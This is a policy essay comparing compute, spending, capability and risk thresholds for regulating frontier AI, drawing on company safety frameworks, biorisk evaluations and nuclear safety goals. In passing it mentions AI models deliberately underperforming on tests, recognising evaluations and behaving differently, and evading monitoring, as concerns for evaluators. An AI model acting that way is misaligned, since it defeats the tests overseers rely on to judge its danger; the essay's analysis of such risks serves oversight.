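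Compute is still relevant, though. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained the seven models with the highest public estimates of training compute, and leading companies keep buying more chips. No one has found another measure of a model that is available before training. Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a first filter still holds, but a filter at 10^26 operations now misses some of the models regulators most need to find. Hooker's proposals included thresholds that change as the industry does and an index that combines several measures of risk.

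### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53, which set a threshold of 10^26, but called that number a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently, but that this would be reasonable.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has led the opposition. In October he wrote that a draft federal bill by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation, Sacks objected that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for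 leading models. Smaller firms would bear costs that richer rivals could absorb more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Four days later, McCandlish's disclosure weakened the first part of this argument. Sacks's figure fits GPT-6 Astra, but some frontier models exceed 10^25 operations by less than a factor of ten. The part about costs is stronger, because a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $14 million and the price will fall, so many start-ups could eventually cross the threshold.

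However, Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, so a start-up that spends $14 million on one model would have no new duties until it also passed the test for size. Whether Sacks is right depends mostly on where legislators set that second threshold and whether they raise it as the industry grows. It also depends on what the duties are. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A small firm with a harmless model has little to fear from such a narrow power, though it could still face the cost of showing that its model is harmless.

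A more basic weakness of a lower threshold is that it becomes outdated. After 1.4 to 3.6 years at the rates in the table of efficiency gains, developers will need only 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. Legislators would then have to lower the threshold again, and each cut would bring in more ordinary models. Lowering it is still worthwhile as a temporary fix, particularly for light duties such as incident reporting.

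### A threshold relative to the frontier

Heim and Koessler mentioned setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest, that would now be 9.4 × 10^25 operations. The Claude models that used far less than 10^26 would still be below it.

The compute needed to reach a given level of danger would also fall faster relative to this threshold than to a fixed one. If the largest runs grow 4.3-fold a year, the threshold rises to 4.0 × 10^26 after one year. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold over the same year, the compute needed to match a current 10^26 model falls to 3.6 × 10^25. Training a model with that ability would take slightly more compute than the threshold at the start of the year and less than a tenth of it at the end.

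If the threshold were set relative to the largest training run, one company could exempt its rivals by training a very large and wasteful model. Regulators would also need to know which run was the largest, but about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Mandatory confidential reports would supply the missing data but would not stop the threshold from drifting.

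A relative threshold makes more sense if the metric is capability. A law could cover any model that scores within a set distance of the best one on agreed tests, whatever its compute. This would be a numerical version of the EU's "high-impact capabilities" standard. It would cover capable models trained with little compute, but older models would still drop out of coverage as the best model improved, and developers would not know whether the law covered a model until they had trained it.

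### Thresholds on a company's research spending

A threshold based on a company's size avoids the problem of efficient models, because size does not depend on how the company trained any one model. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending has been growing about fourfold a year. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, only 1.4% of that quarter's total. A spending threshold could therefore be very high and still cover Anthropic, even if none of its models passed 10^26 operations.

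California's SB 27 shows how easily a compute threshold can bring the problem back. The bill would limit the share of computing power that a "very large frontier developer" may use for frontier research. To qualify, a company must have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. These companies would also have to wait a set period before using a new model above 10^25 operations for their own research. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but warns that companies could avoid the waiting period, and perhaps the limit as well, by doing research with models below 10^25. Only spending on models above that threshold counts towards the $1 billion, so companies might also be able to avoid being defined as very large frontier developers.

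Lifland and colleagues think that a new model below 10^25 can probably already beat the larger, older models that companies could use during a wait of several months. That seems too strong given the measured rates of progress. At 2.8-fold a year, six months of progress is equivalent to using about 1.7 times as much compute, and even at 5.3-fold, only 2.3 times as much. A new model just below 10^25 could therefore match an older one at about 2 × 10^25, but not one at 10^26. The claim would hold more widely if progress has accelerated as much as OpenAI's loss data suggest. Either way, their proposal to remove or revise the exemption is sensible, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford to follow the rules for all its models.

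Lifland and colleagues identify two other ways around the bill. Start-ups could do research with a large developer's newest model without waiting, and the results might reach the developer. The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its operations, so a company with several kinds of chip could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest. Independent checks of the reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the limit takes effect.

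Regulators would need good data on how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this data, along with how much AI research AI models do and how well staff oversee those models. These figures are useful with or without a legal limit, but outsiders would have to verify them.

No spending threshold will cover a small company that distils or modifies a powerful model. Spending thresholds work best for imposing expensive duties on leading companies, such as letting evaluators work inside the company. Duties that apply to a dangerous model whichever company has it need some test of the model itself.

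### Compute as a first filter, followed by tests

The remaining option is to keep compute as an easy first filter and use tests to decide which models face heavier duties. Like a rebuttable presumption, this helps only with over-inclusion, because nobody has to test a capable model below the threshold.

Setting thresholds on pre-training loss instead of compute might narrow this gap. A model trained with better methods has a lower loss for the same compute, so a loss threshold would catch some efficient models that a compute threshold misses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies use pre-training loss to set shared limits on AI development. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who called this "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the acceleration in AI research seems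 to come from using compute more efficiently.

But loss fails as a measure of capability when models rely heavily on reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's figures, a threshold between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would cover GPT-4.5 and exempt o3, the more capable model. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models harder to align. Each company also measures loss on its own private text, so regulators would need a common secret sample to compare results.

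Kaplan would instead test what finished models can do, test whether they can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A regulator could require these tests for every important model from a company above a spending threshold, including models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. For other companies, the regulator could keep compute as one trigger for testing, alongside short screening tests for a few dangers, such as hacking. A screening test would cost a small developer much less than a full safety programme, but it would have to detect whether the developer had trained its model to do badly on purpose.

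## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The leading AI companies already test their own models for dangerous capabilities. Each has published a safety framework that lists these capabilities and the safeguards the company will apply when a model reaches them. These capability thresholds can cover efficient models that compute thresholds miss, but the company that has to follow them also writes them, runs the tests and judges the results.

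### Levels at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It has thresholds for four dangers: helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, helping them develop new ones, sabotage by a model that an organisation relies on heavily, and the automation of research, above all AI research.

OpenAI applies two capability levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

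Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". According to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company sets them by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and working out the minimum abilities each would require. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the addition but found that the company still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The same criticism applies, to varying degrees, to the other two companies.

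### Anthropic's two thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic calls its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such work requires. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if it lets this team do what would require one of a few hundred top specialists in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline makes the threshold more durable, because new models would look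 less and less dangerous if Anthropic compared each one with the previous year's.

Neither threshold contains a number, and no company can test a model by having people build a weapon. Anthropic therefore uses safer substitutes, which for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, included exercises with human participants and automated tasks such as designing RNA sequences (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). No score on these tests automatically means that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's staff weigh all the results and write an argument about whether the model meets the threshold's description.

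Anthropic once used a numerical safety margin in its 2023 policy, under which it tested a model each time the model's "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to raise an alarm while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the threshold. A model that just avoided the alarm could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, leading models use up a sixfold margin in about nine months.

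Anthropic dropped this margin in October 2024. On its policy history page, the company explains that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It now maintains a margin mostly by applying safeguards before the evidence is conclusive.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic must get outside review if the trust requests it, or if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important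 information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so it largely controls when outsiders must check its work.

A model at CB-1 gets what Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections. These include security measures against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers, which are smaller AI models that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. At CB-2, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security at that level, but does not commit to doing so alone.

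These safeguards can block too much or too little. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, to cut biology blocks by about 85%, because they were stopping too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the classifiers continued to block fields such as virology and toxicology. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its biology filters had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious finding in the company's risk report. Anthropic had correctly decided that its models needed the filters, but such a decision is of little use unless someone checks that the filters are running.

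### The precautionary activations of 2025

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The company had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold but, according to the model's *System card* (2025), could not rule it out.

In one of the tests, people without special expertise wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a gain of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that a fivefold gain would add significant risk. The measured gain was below both figures, but each average was uncertain by about 13 percentage points, so the true gain could easily have been above 2.8-fold.

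OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that could browse the web and use software, as having High capability in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for help with such weapons.

A pandemic would harm society far more than blocking some biology conversations would harm a company, so even a small probability of a pandemic justifies blocking them. Unclear evidence is a weaker reason for expensive measures, such as stopping development, and companies are less likely to take them.

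In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out cybersecurity capability at the Critical level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development but gave few details. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's summary of the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. A company in that position has to design its most demanding safeguards after it has the model that needs them.

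### The decisions on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

In 2026 Anthropic's main question in biology became whether its models had crossed the higher threshold, CB-2, rather than the lower one. The decision was closest for Claude Mythos 5, released mid-year. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

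| Model | Date | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Mid-2026 | Not crossed, but much less clear than before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Not crossed, because of weaknesses also found in Mythos 5.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Not crossed |

Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic nevertheless released it with the expanded biology safeguards introduced for Fable 5. Under its policy, Anthropic's main commitment for CB-2 is to protect against a wider range of uses, so it had already done much of what crossing that threshold would require.

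*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* uses the Mythos 5 decision to argue that companies now take many important precautions between thresholds, where their policies give little guidance. It proposes warning levels based on the obstacles to making a weapon that a model has removed. These levels would be more informative than a single yes-or-no judgement, but each would need its own tests.

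For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work for up to 16 hours on projects about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

- 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.
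- No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how new an idea was and misjudged which technical details mattered.

Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made the work more than seven times faster. That is a lot of help, but CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a top specialist, and a specialist whose best plan scored 3 out of 10 for feasibility would not be worth recruiting. Anthropic's decision therefore seems right under CB-2's current wording.

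Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected to how Anthropic reached it. Anthropic never said which results would have counted as crossing the threshold, so outsiders could not tell how close the model was. Each model has also been only slightly better than the last, which makes it easy to approve each one by comparing it with its predecessor. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubts that such tests will reveal the danger beforehand. Anthropic could answer the first objection by publishing, before it tests a model, the feasibility score that would change its decision.

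### A randomized trial in a real laboratory

Written tests also don't measure the practical skill needed to make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of how much AI models help with practical work. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models.

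| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core set of tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 69% | 55% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and a combined analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, where a value below 1 means that AI reduced success.

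The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on completing the whole set. With about 77 people in each group and a success rate near 6%, it could reliably detect an improvement only if AI roughly tripled the rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. The result is therefore poor evidence that current models are safe.

In one study, Opus 4 raised scores on written plans about 2.5-fold. In another, models of the same period gave novices a much smaller advantage in the laboratory, if any. The comparison is rough because the studies measured different things, but it suggests that a model can greatly improve a plan without enabling the planner to carry it out. If so, a threshold based on written tests will tend to apply too early. This gives it a hidden safety margin, but nobody knows how large the margin is or whether it is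 shrinking.

The safeguards that companies activated in 2025 may have been unnecessary for novices, but activating them was still reasonable because the companies had to decide before the trial's results were available, and the safeguards were fairly cheap. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last participants finished, by which time the companies had released newer models. Laboratory trials therefore take too long to guide the release of a particular model. Repeated trials could show how scores on written tests relate to practical ability, which would let companies set more sensible thresholds for those tests.

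The trial is less relevant to CB-2, because the team Anthropic has in mind already knows how to work in a laboratory. A test of planning and judgement would better reflect the danger in that case.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops measuring progress once models get nearly everything right. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, notes that the model had reached the top of the scale on many of them. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as good as the test can measure, but not how much better it is. Companies can then rule out a dangerous capability only by argument or by writing a harder test.

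A company can also benefit from the dispute over what a high score means. A version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are reasonable, but Anthropic had linked the range to the threshold in advance, and a range does little to constrain a company that can set it aside when a model reaches it. In 2025, Anthropic had added safeguards when its evidence in biology was inconclusive.

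The same problem affects tests of whether a model can automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz supported the release but warned that the process "is breaking down".

By November METR had reached a similar conclusion about the whole field, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures a model by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. That length was about one hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks it had reached up to 27 hours for public models, and METR found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach tasks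 of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in roughly nine months. Testers would have to write such tasks and pay skilled people to attempt them, and the tasks would soon become too easy. The most valuable research tasks are also hard to score because they have no single right answer.

Results depend on how hard the testers try, too. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts with a probability of

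1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

A model is much more useful than a single attempt suggests to an attacker who can recognise a correct answer, because the attacker can keep trying until one appears. Anthropic's review of its first year of testing found that some tests had not let the model make several attempts or reason step by step. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, teams also reported serious problems with the software around the model, so the same model might have scored higher with better software.

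A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this may be more common than the company believes. All these errors tend to make a model look less capable than it is, except when an overeager model recognises a test. This is a good reason to set a threshold below the level that would be dangerous.

Independent testers could reduce some of these problems, but their role is often limited. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to test whether it could dramatically speed up AI research. METR said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

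### Thresholds revised as models approach them

Companies have repeatedly changed their thresholds and safeguards when their models were close to a threshold. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, which it first applied eight days later. It argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk.

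Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its previous policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* reported that in late 2025 the company had been prioritising preparations for the next level, ASL-4, in biology. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that version 3.0 stopped listing required safeguards for future levels and turned some of the company's commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

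Anthropic's reasons were that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid and that a company that paused alone might leave the field to less careful competitors. The second reason is serious, because one company's restraint does little if others release equally dangerous models. But competitors already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise. A commitment that a company drops when it becomes hard to keep gives the public little protection, even if dropping it is the best choice at the time.

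Anthropic then reworded two of the thresholds themselves.

| Threshold | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| New biological or chemical weapons (changed in May 2026) | The model can significantly help attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | The model can replace scarce, world-leading expertise for a well-resourced team, with damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
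| Automated AI research (changed in April and July 2026) | AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one | Overall progress is at least twice as fast as expected and as the previous record, AI research tools plausibly explain much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely |

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic called its change to the biology threshold a clarification. The new wording is more specific. It lowers the damage a weapon must be able to cause but raises the amount of help the model must give. Soon afterwards, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. That judgment would have been much harder to defend under the old wording, though Anthropic could still have argued that the resulting weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19.

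In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it reasonable to treat a model's ability to replace scarce experts as the main danger, but worries about ignoring other dangers. For example, a model might help many ordinary scientists a little, or suggest a method that doesn't require a top specialist. Mowshowitz also expects companies to rewrite any threshold that a model technically crosses without seeming harmful.

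The July change to the research threshold matters for a similar reason. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI tools kept it steady. The tools would have doubled the pace from what it would have been without them, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed because the overall pace had not changed. It argues that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration, and that steady progress is a reason to expect more steady progress.

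Early in November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold. An estimate of 1.9 is very close to a doubling, but it compares Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI, while the threshold now concerns the overall trend. The overall trend is a better sign of runaway progress, but it can hide how much a company already depends on AI to do its research.

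Some revisions made the rules stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. Many of the other changes had good technical reasons, and a badly worded threshold is worth fixing. American officials also had good reasons for raising the export limits on computers, but the AI companies are changing rules that apply to themselves, often when a model is close to a threshold. A simple remedy would be to judge the next few models under both the old and new wordings and publish both results, so that readers could see whether the new wording had changed a decision.

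### Company thresholds in law

Legislators have increasingly built on these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with capability thresholds that they choose themselves, and lets the state penalise a developer that does not follow its own framework. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to define measurable tiers of risk and leave a safety margin. Every company that signs its safety chapter must also assess four dangers: cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

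Naming the dangers in law has had some effect. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and said it would handle the risk in other ways. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on managing systemic risk, has tiers for all four of the code's dangers, including harmful manipulation. A company can no longer drop one of these dangers from its legal assessment just by revising its voluntary policy.

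Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Policy that remains voluntary and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that it uses to meet its obligations in California and the EU. Separating them keeps the voluntary policy focused on the worst risks, but it probably means that regulators cannot enforce some of Anthropic's best-known promises.

Neither law says how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, or which test score would show it. Under SB 53, a developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore punish a company for breaking its own rule, but has little power over a company that weakens the rule first. The European Commission has more power because it can evaluate a model itself rather than accept the provider's judgement. To use that power well, it would need its own tests to be as good as the companies'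 and still hard enough to measure what the newest models can do.

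## Limits on the risk itself, in nuclear safety and in AI

The danger a model poses depends on its capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, whether its safeguards hold and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold accounts for all of these by limiting the probability of harm, its size, or both. American nuclear regulators have had such limits since the 1980s. AI legislators have begun to specify amounts of harm in law, but usually not probabilities.

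### The American safety goals of 1986

Early nuclear regulators required cautious engineering but never stated how much risk they accepted. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential inquiry urged the agency that licenses American reactors to explain its approach to safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts what followed. After a two-year trial, the Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical goals in 1986:

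- For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of immediate death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The NRC assumes that about 5 in every 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year. The limit on immediate deaths is therefore

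0.001 × (5 × 10^-4) = 5 × 10^-7

or five in ten million a year. If 2,000 people lived within a mile of a plant that just met this goal, a reactor accident would kill one of them every thousand years on average.

The 0.1% was a judgement about what people would accept. The NRC thought it low enough that a plant's neighbours would have no special reason to worry, while many in the industry had asked for 1%. The agency added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

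A limit defined as a share of other risks can change for reasons unrelated to reactors. The rate of accidental death rose to 6.8 in 10,000 by 2022, largely because of drug overdoses, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024). The rate of fatal cancer fell from 2 in 1,000 in 1999 to 1.4 in 1,000 because treatment improved and fewer people got cancer. If the NRC updated both figures, it would allow reactors to cause 36% more immediate deaths and 30% fewer cancer deaths. The NRC has kept the old figures, so its limits have not changed.

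### From deaths to damaged reactors

A death rate of five in ten million is too low to check by counting deaths. NRC staff therefore worked out how often a reactor could have a serious accident and still meet the goals. They used a study of one plant, Surry in Virginia. The study estimated the chance that a person nearby would die in each kind of accident.

| | Immediate death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
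| Risk from other causes, per year | 5 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-3 |
| Goal (0.1% of that) | 5 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| Chance of death in the accident chosen as the worst case | 3% | 0.4% |
| Accidents a year that would just meet the goal | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| Limit after rounding down | 1 × 10^-5 | 1 × 10^-4 |
| Kind of accident | Large release before people can evacuate | Severe damage to the reactor's core |

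The rounded limit in the right-hand column, one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation, is the best-known figure in American reactor safety. It is stricter than the cancer goal requires, because rounding alone makes it five times stricter and the calculation assumes that core damage always leads to a large release. When the core was damaged at Three Mile Island, the containment building kept nearly all the dangerous material inside. The Surry study put the plant's total risk of immediate death at about 1.6 × 10^-8 a year, a thirtieth of the goal for immediate death.

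Core damage is a proxy for deaths, and how many deaths it would cause depends on the technology. The calculation assumed a reactor producing 2,441 megawatts of heat. Some companies now propose reactors of about 5 megawatts, which contain so little radioactive material that a damaged core would threaten far fewer people. For these reactors, the same limit on core damage would be much stricter than the health goals require.

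The NRC also had trouble specifying which accidents to limit. In 1986 it proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years of operation, but it did not define "large". Its staff worked on a definition for years. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the NRC let them stop working on it.

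The goals also leave out harm other than death. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation killed few people, if any. Almost none of that harm would count under the American goals. NRC staff had raised the problem of contaminated land in 1997 and again in 2000, and after Fukushima they offered to explore a separate policy on property damage. The commissioners chose to update the agency's guidance on costs and benefits instead.

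### Two limits in Britain

British regulators set two limits on the risk a nuclear plant poses to a member of the public, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means making every safety improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

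For example, suppose a plant exposes 10,000 people to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year each, which is in the middle band. An improvement that halved the risk would prevent 0.05 deaths a year, or two deaths over 40 years. If the regulator values each prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £4 million. If it treats three times the benefit as the point of gross disproportion, the operator must make the improvement at any cost up to £12 million. (These inputs are invented.)

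An operator that only has to meet a single limit has no reason to make a cheap improvement once it is below that limit. The middle band gives it a reason to do so, and also makes the exact position of each limit less important. Critics object that "reasonably practicable" is vague, encourages too much caution and discourages innovation.

### How engineers estimate the risk

Accidents are too rare for engineers to measure a plant's risk directly, so they calculate it from smaller failures that happen more often. A fault tree starts with a serious failure, such as the loss of all electrical power, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If several faults must occur together, engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when each is small. An event tree then works forwards from the failure to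 its possible consequences. The first full study of this kind for American reactors appeared in 1975.

Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid once every 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50. These numbers are invented. The frequency of losing all power is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 2 × 10^-5 a year

This assumes that the generators fail independently. If one generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel or a flood, the chance that both fail rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014. The result is then 7 × 10^-5, more than three times as high. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed knocked out nearly all the backup generators at once.

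Small choices like this can greatly change the estimated risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, compared two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. In the original calculations, an accident at Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was twice as likely. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in some other reactors had been much less reliable in practice than the risk assessments assumed.

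### The record of reactor accidents

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five have had major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, a rate two and a half times the American limit on core damage.

The comparison changes if the three reactors at Fukushima, which the same tsunami disabled, count as one accident. If every reactor just met the limit, there would be an average of two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about a third, so the record is consistent with the limit. But plant owners' estimates are often several times lower than the limit. If the true average risk were 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents would be below 1%.

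Chernobyl is a poor guide to American plants because its design was much less safe. The United States has had one major meltdown at a power plant in about 5,000 reactor-years. With only one event, the true rate is probably between 1 in 900 and 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year, so even decades of operation cannot show whether a typical American plant meets the limit or misses it by a factor of ten.

In 1987 the advisory committee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict" risk. It recommended using the health goals to judge the regulations as a whole, and the NRC broadly agreed. In 1990 the NRC noted that a sample of plants seemed to do better than the goals required, but it ruled out using such estimates as licensing standards. A plant must meet detailed engineering rules, and the agency uses risk estimates to help decide whether a new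 rule is worth imposing and whether to let an owner change a plant. In 2024 the commissioners again declined to make the health goals a legal requirement, this time for new kinds of reactor.

### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommend a similar indirect role for risk thresholds in AI. They see training compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. In principle, risk would be the best basis for decisions because it is what society cares about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably enough.

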